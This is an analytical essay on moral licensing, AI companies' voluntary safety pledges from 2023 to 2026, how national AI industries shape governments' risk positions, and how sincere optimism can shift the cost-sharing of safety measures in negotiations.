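One of psychologists' two explanations for licensing is that people earn moral credits from good deeds and use them to offset a deed they know is bad. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) describes an experiment in which people who had been given the chance to buy green products went on to share less money and steal more. The credit explanation fits this result better than the other one, because stealing is plainly wrong whatever someone bought beforehand.

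A good record may also act as moral credentials, which change how a later act looks. A manager who has promoted several women may feel sure that choosing a man this time has nothing to do with prejudice. She doesn't think she is using up moral credit, because she doesn't think the choice is bad. Credentials are therefore closer to sincere free-riding than credits are.

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, tested moral credentials on students at Princeton. In their first experiment, some students judged whether five harsh statements about "most women" were right or wrong, such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged milder versions about "some women", and a third group saw no statements. Students rejected about four of the five harsh statements, compared with two and a half of the milder ones. All the students then imagined hiring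 someone to negotiate with building contractors, and rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning no difference and higher scores favoring a man. Men who had seen the harsh statements averaged 5.1, against 4.4 for those who had seen the mild ones and 4.6 for those who had seen none. Women's answers didn't differ between the groups, perhaps because the statements insulted them.

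In the second experiment, 132 students chose the best of five job applicants. The outstanding applicant was a white man for some students and a white woman or a Black man for others. Students who had seen an outstanding woman or Black man were then more inclined to say that a different job suited a man, or a white person (4.8 against 4.4). Choosing the obviously best candidate had required no sacrifice and showed very little about their attitudes. If such an easy choice can earn credentials, a company could earn them by promising what it was going to do anyway.

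The third experiment tested whether the students were reassuring themselves or trying to impress the experimenter. For some of them, a second experimenter who did not know about the earlier choice collected the later answer. These students favoured a white candidate about as much as those who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9, against 4.2 without credentials). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by affecting a person's self-image, but only 30 students took part, in three groups.

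### How secure is the effect?

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to moderate. Effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. A second review, of 106 studies, found an average effect of 0.32.

Kuper and Bott checked the data behind both reviews. In the second, they found one effect of about 0.5 that the reviewers had entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. After they corrected the errors and merged overlapping results, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27. They then adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect over those that don't. One method, which uses the fact that small studies had reported the largest effects, reduced the average to −0.05, which is indistinguishable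 from zero. Another, which estimates how many studies without a significant result are missing, gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high, and that the true average is very small.

Large replications have also found little or no effect. Many Labs 3, a multi-laboratory replication project, found an effect of 0.15 among 3,134 people. Two other sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 people, found none. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment under a plan fixed in advance. Chambers (2024), the editor who assessed their report, headed his verdict *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*. One reviewer suggested that the meaning of the first choice may have changed, because students twenty years ago may have felt that they were choosing a Black or female applicant despite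 her race or sex, while students today may feel that they are choosing her because of it.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the mixed results in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*. They reviewed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found that, before any correction for publication bias, the moral licensing effect was 0.65 when somebody observed the participants and 0.13 when nobody did.

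The last column below converts each effect into the chance that a random person who has just done something good behaves worse than a random person who has not. At 50%, the good deed makes no difference.

| Estimate | Effect size | Chance of behaving worse |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, before correction for publication bias | 0.27 | 58% |
| Kuper and Bott, corrected for missing studies | 0.18 | 55% |
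| Kuper and Bott, corrected for small studies | −0.05 | 49% |
| Many Labs 3 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed, corrected | 0.51 | 64% |
| Rotella and colleagues, not observed, corrected | −0.01 | 50% |

The result for observed people comes from only 11 effects and 546 participants, so it could easily change. If it holds, licensing mostly concerns reputation. A person who slackens only when others have seen her good deed isn't necessarily deceiving herself, so licensing would explain less about sincere optimism than Monin and Miller's third experiment suggested. Companies make their pledges in public but usually decide in private how many weeks to spend on testing, and none of these experiments closely resembles that situation.

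### When a promise binds

Psychologists have also found the opposite of licensing. In the best-known experiments, people who agreed to a small request, such as answering a short telephone survey about household products, were later more willing to agree to a large one, such as letting five men inspect their home for two hours. Having helped once, they saw themselves as helpful and acted that way.

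Monin and Miller suggest that the effect of a good record depends on how clearly wrong the later act is. A good record makes an ambiguous act look innocent, but a flagrant act makes the record look false, so the record holds people back. Suppose a company has promised to test its models thoroughly. The promise makes it easier to see a cut in testing from six weeks to five as efficiency, but releasing a model without any tests would make the promise look like a lie. A pledge could therefore encourage small lapses and prevent large ones. If the pledge is vague, hardly anything clearly breaches it, so more of the company's lapses will look innocent.

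The argument is plausible, but Rotella and colleagues found that the size of the effect did not depend on how ambiguous the second act was. Their coders judged the ambiguity of each act, and participants may have seen it differently.

Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists other conditions that may matter but says they are poorly understood. Licensing seems more likely when the good deed was recent, required no sacrifice, or is seen as progress towards a goal. Consistency seems more likely when the deed was long ago, required sacrifice, or is seen as a commitment to a value. An AI pledge is a commitment, but signing one usually requires no sacrifice, so these conditions give no clear prediction. They do suggest that delaying a training run would make a company more likely to stay careful than signing a document would.

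### Good causes and bad behaviour in firms

A company's pledge also differs from the laboratory cases in that the executives who sign it are rarely the engineers who cut corners. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2020) tested whether an employer's good deeds can license its workers to behave badly. They hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about the firm's support for a good cause. This increased the number who shirked their main duties by 24%. List and Momeni think the workers felt entitled to slack because they were part of something good.

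Shirking harmed the employer, not the public, and short-term workers have little loyalty to a firm. Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the reverse when they asked full-time American workers about their intentions. Workers who thought their employer did good were less inclined to lie to it, apparently because lying would have made them feel worse. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, but these workers' jobs were more like an AI engineer's.

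The chemical industry has a longer record of such pledges. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical makers set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. After allowing for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

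This is the best evidence from any industry that a voluntary pledge can leave the public worse off. It doesn't show that managers felt morally licensed, because membership may instead have reassured regulators and neighbours, and so reduced the pressure on firms to spend money on cleaner equipment. Economists could detect the effect only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had signed a pledge. AI companies don't report careless behaviour in any comparable way.

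### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024, but nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in new models, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports, study risks to society and apply AI to major social problems.

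Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in each company's publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average was 17% if Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no marks, as in the paper's text, or 23% if it gets full marks, as in the paper's table. Some companies may protect their weights well and say nothing about it, since publishing the details could help a thief.

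Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This suggests that companies mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice, but it doesn't show that signing made them less careful elsewhere.

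The scoring could not have revealed licensing in any case. Licensing combines a good act with a bad one, and companies got credit for a good step even if they also did something contrary to it. Meta earned a point on protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues also say that nobody can tell from public information whether companies acted differently because of the commitments.

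Some companies said they had kept their pledges when Wang and colleagues thought they had not. Meta counted its public descriptions of its models as sharing information about risks. Salesforce cited a reward scheme for finding security flaws without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. An executive who believes such claims about her own company has given herself a credential. But the pledges were worded vaguely enough for honest disagreement, and Wang's two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their judgements.

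### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Several were from outside the United States, including Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. All sixteen promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and it promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

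Most of the sixteen original signatories published a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with such policies, including ten of the original signatories. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It is easy to verify that a company has published a policy, but harder to verify that the company follows it.

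Google had signed both sets of promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment, before publishing its safety report. Monin and Miller's theory predicts carelessness here, since someone proud of Google's safety record could easily feel that an experiment didn't count as a release. But a manager without that pride, who only wanted to keep up with OpenAI, would have made the same decision.

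### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was stricter than either set of joint commitments. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on Risk Reports and published plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

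This looks like a company becoming less careful after promising to be careful, but it fits licensing poorly. A licensed company would keep its promise on paper and become less careful in practice, feeling that its good reputation excused the lapse. Anthropic openly changed the promise and faced criticism for it. If the old promise had not constrained the company, Anthropic would have had little need to change it, so the rewrite is some evidence that specific pledges do bind companies.

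The new condition can be defended. A company that pauses while an equally capable rival continues may achieve little, and keeping a modest promise may do more good than breaking an ambitious one. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, and people with a stake in continuing are poorly placed to judge. If several companies adopted the same condition and each sincerely thought its lead too small, none would pause.

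Anthropic's later decision to delay its next big training run doesn't suggest that its reputation has made it complacent.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

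The accord includes more checking than the 2023 promises did, at least on paper. It is too recent to have a record of compliance, and changes in the signatories' conduct will be hard to attribute to it. For example, OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors followed from a promise that Sam Altman made more than two weeks before the accord.

### Other reasons why pledges and carelessness might go together

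A company may sign a pledge as public relations, with no intention of changing anything. Its conduct would then stay the same, without any moral licensing. A company may also sign because it expects to be careless later and wants cover. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to show that they weren't racist. If executives behave the same way, they may have already planned the carelessness that follows a pledge. The pledge wouldn't have caused it, though it might have made it easier to carry out.

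Competition can make every company test less, whether or not it has signed a safety pledge. New evidence can also lead a company to test less. If earlier tests for a particular danger found nothing, testing less for it may be a reasonable response to what the company has learned.

Companies that sign may differ from those that don't. The seven that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Simply comparing signatories with other companies would therefore make pledges look more useful than they are.

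Suppose that researchers knew how long companies tested each model before release, in the year before a pledge and the year after it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 10 weeks | 7 weeks | −3 |
| Companies that didn't | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | −2 |

The signatories are more careful in both years, which is selection. Both groups test less in the second year, perhaps because competition has become fiercer. The effect of the pledge is at most the difference between the two changes,

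(7 − 10) − (4 − 6) = −1 week.

Even this one-week difference is an effect of the pledge only if the two groups were following the same trend before anyone signed. It could also reflect plans to cut testing that some executives made before signing. To distinguish licensing from such plans, researchers would need internal forecasts of testing time from before the pledge. If a company forecast ten weeks, signed, and then tested for nine, with no change in competition or evidence, the pledge would be a likely cause.

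Almost all leading AI companies have signed some safety pledge, so there may be no good comparison group. An experiment inside the companies would avoid this problem. Researchers could give staff a realistic decision about releasing a model after an ambiguous safety result. Half would first read their employer's pledge and what it had done to keep it, and half would read something unrelated. If the first group approved the release more often, reading about the pledge would have made them less careful. Some people in each group could expect colleagues to see their answers, which would test Rotella's finding about observation. The experiment would only measure the effect of thinking about a pledge, but having one might also influence staff who never think about it.

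A study would need about 500 people in each half to reliably detect a licensing effect of 0.18, the higher of Kuper and Bott's corrected estimates, but only about 60 in each half to detect an effect of 0.51. The July letter on slowing down has enough signatories for either study, if their employers let them take part.

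## Do governments' views of AI risk follow their industries' interests?

Governments could turn the companies' voluntary pledges into law, but a strict law on AI could reduce a country's employment, tax revenue and military advantage. Officials in a country with a large AI industry may therefore be tempted to think that the danger is small. If this temptation affects their views, governments with larger AI industries should rate the risk lower.

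### Pushers and draggers

Political scientists found a related pattern in environmental talks. In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) restate their 1994 model, which uses the damage that pollution does to a country (its "ecological vulnerability") and the country's cost of cutting that pollution to predict how strict a treaty it will want.

| | Low cost of action | High cost of action |
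|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher: demands strict rules | Intermediate: needs protection but finds it expensive |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander: gains little from rules but could easily accept them | Dragger: resists strict rules |

The model fitted the ozone layer talks well. In the acid rain talks it explained only the pushers' behavior, because most other countries stayed passive whatever their interests. Rowlands later applied it to 24 countries' climate change policies, sorting the countries into pushers, draggers and intermediates. Eleven behaved as predicted, compared with about eight expected from random guessing among the three types.

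In the model, countries can disagree about a safety rule without anyone holding a false belief. Suppose two countries both put the risk at 10% and the rule is worth 1 to each, as the measure in the five-actor example was to a self-interested actor with the same estimate. If the rule costs 0.5 in the country with a small industry and 3 in the country with a large one, the first will support it and the second will oppose it.

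Motivated belief adds another step, in which the cost of acting changes how vulnerable a country thinks it is. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that governments act on the vulnerability they perceive, and that this perception can change when the environment doesn't. West Germany changed its acid rain policy in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly acid rain had damaged their forests. The United States, which tended to delay action on climate change, cited both scientific uncertainty and the high cost of cutting emissions. These are separate reasons, but a country that gives both may have let the cost influence its view of the science, or may have used the uncertainty as a more respectable excuse.

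Every country is highly vulnerable to a loss of control over AI, so the bottom row of the table should be empty. Countries with small AI industries should be pushers, and those with large ones should be intermediates. A government that behaves like a dragger on AI either thinks the danger is small or isn't acting on its country's interests as the model defines them.

### Oil workers and climate change

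Climate change offers the best evidence that people's livelihoods affect how they see a danger. *Fossil Fuel Employment and Public Opinion about Climate Change* found that people in Norway who work with fossil fuels accept the main findings of climate science less than the general population does. Using a poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries, the Lloyd's Register Foundation found less concern about climate change in countries that rely on fossil fuels, including Norway, Canada and Saudi Arabia. People in Alberta, Canada's leading fossil fuel producer, were less likely than other Canadians to see climate change as a threat. Federal policy can't easily explain this difference within Canada, though provincial politics might.

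People who doubt climate science may be more willing to work in oil, so a link between the job and the belief could reflect selection. To address this, Campa and Szucs (2026) studied mass layoffs in American coal mining, which end miners' financial dependence on coal but change nothing about the climate. They interpret the results as evidence of motivated reasoning, arguing that people who depend on the industry find it hard to accept climate change and still think well of themselves. Losing a job also changes whom miners talk to and which politicians they blame, so self-image may not be the whole explanation.

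*Fossil fuels, employment, and support for climate policies* (Tvinnereim and Ivarsflaten, 2016) found that fossil-fuel workers were less likely to support the climate policies that would cost their own industry most, but supported other climate policies as much as everyone else. People who had persuaded themselves that climate change was harmless would have little reason to support any of these policies. A simpler explanation may be that many of these workers accepted the danger and defended their jobs anyway, which is ordinary free-riding.

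### Five governments compared

The industry figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Its count of notable models relies on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Most of the government positions up to 2025 come from *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump's remarks of November 2026 appear in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Xi's in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

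| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Official position on severe risk | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 50 | November 2026: AI is "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" | Set up a testing centre under President Biden; refused the Paris declaration in February 2025, under President Trump |
| China | $12.4 billion | 30 | November 2026: AI must remain "under human control" | Had set up its own version of a safety institute by early 2025; signed the Paris declaration |
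| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 1 | November 2023: hosted the first summit on AI safety | Refused the Paris declaration in February 2025, and its safety institute became a "security" institute |
| France | $4.4 billion | 1 | November 2023: the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the technology | Hosted the 2025 summit and made investment its main theme |
| European Union | $20.9 billion (all of Europe, including Britain) | 2 | Binding rules for general-purpose models | Weakened the draft rules in late 2023; promised large investments in February 2025 |

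The investment figures leave out government money. Chinese state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, so China's real total is higher. Britain's count of one notable model also looks low given that Google DeepMind is based there, though its owner is American.

The United States fits the theory best. Its industry is by far the largest, private investment in it grew by 160% in 2025, and its president plays down the danger. China has the second-largest industry, but officially it takes the risk more seriously than the United States does. Official statements are easy to make, though, and Xi's remark did not commit China to any action.

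### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

In autumn 2023, EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They had been moving towards stricter duties for makers of the most powerful foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. At a technical meeting on 9 November, some governments opposed any rules for these models. The European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) blamed a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from national AI companies. The best known of these companies were Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral AI in France.

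France's stake was new, because Mistral was founded only that April. France is therefore the clearest case in the table of a government changing its position soon after its stake changed.

France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers sign codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that companies would publish technical details of their models, the results of bias studies, and the models' intended uses. The governments argued that the law should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such" because the risks lie in the application, as quoted in BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*.

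The view that the risk lies in applications resembles the excusing belief that one's own share of the danger is small, since it puts most of the cost of safety on the companies that use Mistral's models and not on Mistral. But the idea is older than Mistral. The European Commission's first draft of the law, in 2021, also focused on uses, so an official could have held this view on principle for years. It is reasonable for a biased hiring tool but weak for loss of control, because a sufficiently capable model might cause harm before anyone had built a product with it.

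Italy doesn't fit the industry explanation. It joined the proposal but isn't among the fifteen countries Stanford HAI lists for private AI investment in 2025.

Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that the Commission responded with a compromise that weakened the rules but kept stricter duties for more powerful models. BABL AI notes that a European AI Office and national authorities now oversee enforceable rules with penalties. The industry's interest therefore changed three governments' positions and weakened the law but did not defeat it.

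### The refusals in Paris

In February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. US vice-president JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

The refusals are weak evidence of either government's view of catastrophic risk, because the declaration barely dealt with it. The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), stresses the public interest, access to technology and sustainable development. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. A government unusually worried about AI might have refused for the same reason. Britain gave a similar reason, complaining that the text didn't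 sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment.

The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas suggested in the university's *Expert Comment* that Britain refused because it wanted to stay close to the United States and had long preferred lighter regulation than the EU. He didn't attribute the refusal to Britain's view of the danger.

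The countries that signed the summit's AI declaration weren't necessarily more cautious than the US and UK, which refused. France announced more than €109 billion of investment at the summit. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was "up for grabs" and spoke of €200 billion. Europe appeared to be having second thoughts about regulation, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

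### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration talks about AI in terms of winning. In September 2026 it ordered a new name for the technology, "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). But its officials disagree about how much oversight the industry needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, and Emil Michael at the Pentagon worry more about slowing development down. These officials serve the same country and industry, so the size of the industry can't explain their disagreement.

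Scott Kupor, who helps lead the president's new AI task force, told Curi that "we need to win". He also argued that a fixed law would soon be out of date. That second argument is about laws, not danger, so someone who put the risk at 25% could make it.

The American government's spending is easier to interpret than its speeches. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The American centre receives about one dollar for every $28,600 that private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, compared with roughly one for every $74 in Britain. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

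A government that underfunds its testers and keeps their findings private looks as though it would rather not know about the risks. But OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one large developer isn't asking the government to stay ignorant. The companies' models also still go through voluntary reviews, so officials may be learning things that the public isn't.

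Late in 2026 the administration moved a little towards caution, in the same weeks as Anthropic's record stock-market listing. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies set deadlines for the White House accord on 3 December. Companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. If official optimism rose with the industry's value, the administration should have become less cautious, unless the summer's incidents outweighed that effect.

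### From an industry's interest to a government's position

An industry can influence a government without changing what anyone believes. A minister who is worried about AI may still support weak rules because a company asked for them or threatened to move abroad. This may have happened in Europe in 2023. Taylor Wessing says companies applied pressure, but this doesn't show whether any minister changed his mind about the danger.

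Officials may also sincerely adopt the views of people with a stake, because those are the people they talk to. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of the witnesses testifying about AI rose from 13% to 37%, while the academic share fell to 15%. Trump's first two senior advisers on AI, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists, and Kupor also came from Silicon Valley. All three probably held hopeful views about AI before they entered government, so the president may have selected for optimism when he appointed them. They would then sincerely hold beliefs that suit the industry without anyone lobbying them.

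Rivalry can make a government resist limits on AI even if it fears the technology. A president who thinks AI is dangerous may think it more dangerous in Chinese hands. The United States would then be in the same position as a developer that calls the danger grave and keeps building. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments did agree in September to hold talks on the subject. Talks make sense for governments that take the danger seriously but don't trust each other, though they also require little sacrifice.

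Ideology explains the timing of the American change better than industry does. The United States had the world's largest AI industry under Biden, who set up the testing centre, and under Trump, whose administration refused to sign the Paris declaration weeks after taking office. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Someone who dislikes international rules in general could say this without having a view on AI risk.

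Finally, countries that build the most advanced systems may understand them better, in which case optimism in Washington could be well founded and worry elsewhere could come from ignorance. At their December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, and they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But the people who work most closely with the models are often more worried than Trump is, as the 1,300 signatures on the July letter suggest. Britain also spends far more than the United States on testing, so a government's knowledge doesn't simply grow with its industry.

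### Do citizens share their industry's optimism?

A national stake in AI doesn't reliably make people optimistic about it, since Americans are not among the least worried in the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. According to Stanford HAI, China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore are among the most optimistic countries. China has a large AI industry, but Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are not among the fifteen leading countries for private AI investment.

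This differs from the pattern for fossil fuels, perhaps because fewer people depend on the AI industry. Oil and gas provide jobs for whole regions and pay for public services, so many Norwegians and Albertans have a personal stake in them. AI developers employ far fewer people, and some citizens expect to lose work because of them, so even a large national AI industry doesn't give most people a reason to defend it.

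The surveys are also an imperfect guide to opinions about catastrophe, because they ask about products and services. Someone may like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who said AI products made them nervous rose to 52%. Ipsos says that many people feel both excited and nervous.

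Even if optimism about AI were correlated with the strength of a country's AI industry, the optimism might have come first. Enthusiastic customers make it easier to start AI companies, and voters who like the technology give politicians a reason to subsidise it. Fast economic growth or trust in the government could also produce both the companies and the optimism.

### What the pattern can prove

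Comparing four countries can't establish much about whether official optimism follows private investment. The United States has the most investment, followed by China, Britain and France. Official optimism doesn't follow the same order, mainly because China is out of place, and even an exact match would occur by chance once in 24 times. The EU can't serve as an independent fifth case because France belongs to it.

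Changes over time are more informative. France turned against strict rules on foundation models within months of gaining a company that the rules would have burdened, as the theory predicts. American policy changed with a new president, and Britain's refusal in Paris at least partly followed America's lead. So only one of the three changes followed a new industry interest, and lobbying would explain it at least as well as motivated belief.

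The evidence supports a modest version of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's model, in which the cost of rules to national companies affects what governments will accept. It doesn't show that this cost affects what officials believe about the danger. To show that, researchers would need risk estimates that officials made when no costly rule was at issue. Some governments keep registers that rate the likelihood of dangers such as floods and pandemics. If these registers covered losing control of AI, researchers could check whether a country's estimate fell after it gained a major developer, or rose after a foreign company bought one, relative to the estimates of similar countries whose stake hadn't changed. A takeover would be the closest equivalent to a coal layoff, because it reduces the country's stake without adding evidence about the technology.

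## Can sincere optimism win a better deal in negotiations?

Talks about AI safety eventually have to settle who pays for it. A government that underestimates the danger could benefit, because the side less afraid of the talks failing can hold out for better terms. Its comforting false belief might then also save it money at the other side's expense.

### Splitting a cost of 100

Suppose two states, X and Y, can jointly buy a safety measure for 100. Without it, there is a 0.4 chance of a catastrophe that would cost each state 200, and the measure would remove that risk. The measure is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 to each state, or 160 to both. Neither would pay 100 alone, but both gain if they share the cost and each pays less than 80.

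Economists often assume that equally skilled negotiators split the gains from a deal equally. The gain here is 160 − 100 = 60, so each state pays 50 and comes out 30 ahead.

Now suppose X sincerely believes that the risk is 0.2. It thinks the measure is worth only 40 to it, so the gain that the two sides perceive is 40 + 80 − 100 = 20. If they split that equally, X pays 30 and Y pays 70. As long as a deal is possible, X pays

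50 + 100 × (X's estimate − Y's estimate),

so each percentage point by which X's estimate falls below Y's saves X 1.

X gets the same protection as before for 20 less. X is free-riding but doesn't see it that way, because it estimates that the two states together gain only 80 from a measure that costs 100. It agrees only because Y seems frightened enough to pay most of the cost.

If X's estimate falls below 0.1, X will pay less than 20 and Y will pay at most 80, so there is no deal. There is also no deal if both estimates fall below 0.25, because neither state will then pay 50. Either way, they lose a measure that would actually have been worth 160 to them. Optimism therefore helps X more and more until its estimate reaches 0.1, and just below that point X loses everything it had gained.

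The table shows what each state really gains, compared with having no deal.

| | Y believes 0.4 | Y believes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| X believes 0.4 | X gains 30, Y gains 30 | X gains 10, Y gains 50 |
| X believes 0.2 | X gains 50, Y gains 10 | No deal, so neither gains |

### Why believing works better than bluffing

X could also keep its estimate of 0.4 and claim to believe 0.2. If Y sees through this and insists on an equal split, X will give in, because it still gains by paying 50 for something it values at 80. If X sincerely believed 0.2, it would refuse the split, because it would pay at most 40.

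The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. One of his examples is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. The seller then has to accept that price or lose the sale. A sincere belief keeps X from conceding in much the same way, without a bet.

Y still has to recognise that X is sincere. Trivers's theory of self-deception suggests that Y will, because people who believe what they say don't show the signs of lying, such as nervousness about being caught.

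Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this theory on 288 people who had taken an intelligence test. They told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and was paid for accuracy. The average estimate was 62% among those who expected to persuade others and 58% among the rest. The result depended on a single unusual answer, but a second experiment with 400 people found a slightly larger gap, 61% against 54%.

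The extra confidence also made the persuaders more convincing. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave them partly random feedback, which made some more confident than others with the same ability. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about 0.3 points. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern. They also found that people who expected to persuade others looked for information in ways that got them more flattering feedback.

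Negotiators argue a case more often than they advertise their own abilities. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters have fifteen minutes to prepare. The debaters estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true. One claim was that over 35% of Britons in a poll saw more drawbacks than benefits in the Schengen area, which would help a team arguing against free movement in the EU. Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After they prepared, each group's answers favoured its own side, with a gap of 7 points between them. An hour of debate narrowed the gap only to about 5 points.

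Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not noticeably reduce debaters' bias about the facts. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident that their side had the better case. The adjudicators predicted the bias, so it persists even though people who know debating well are aware of it. Debaters whose beliefs suited their assigned side also scored higher.

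If X and Y disagreed about the risk by as much as these debaters disagreed about facts, X would pay 43 instead of 50. Officials spend months on a national position, which could make them more biased than the debaters, but they also know their subject far better than students who had fifteen minutes to prepare.

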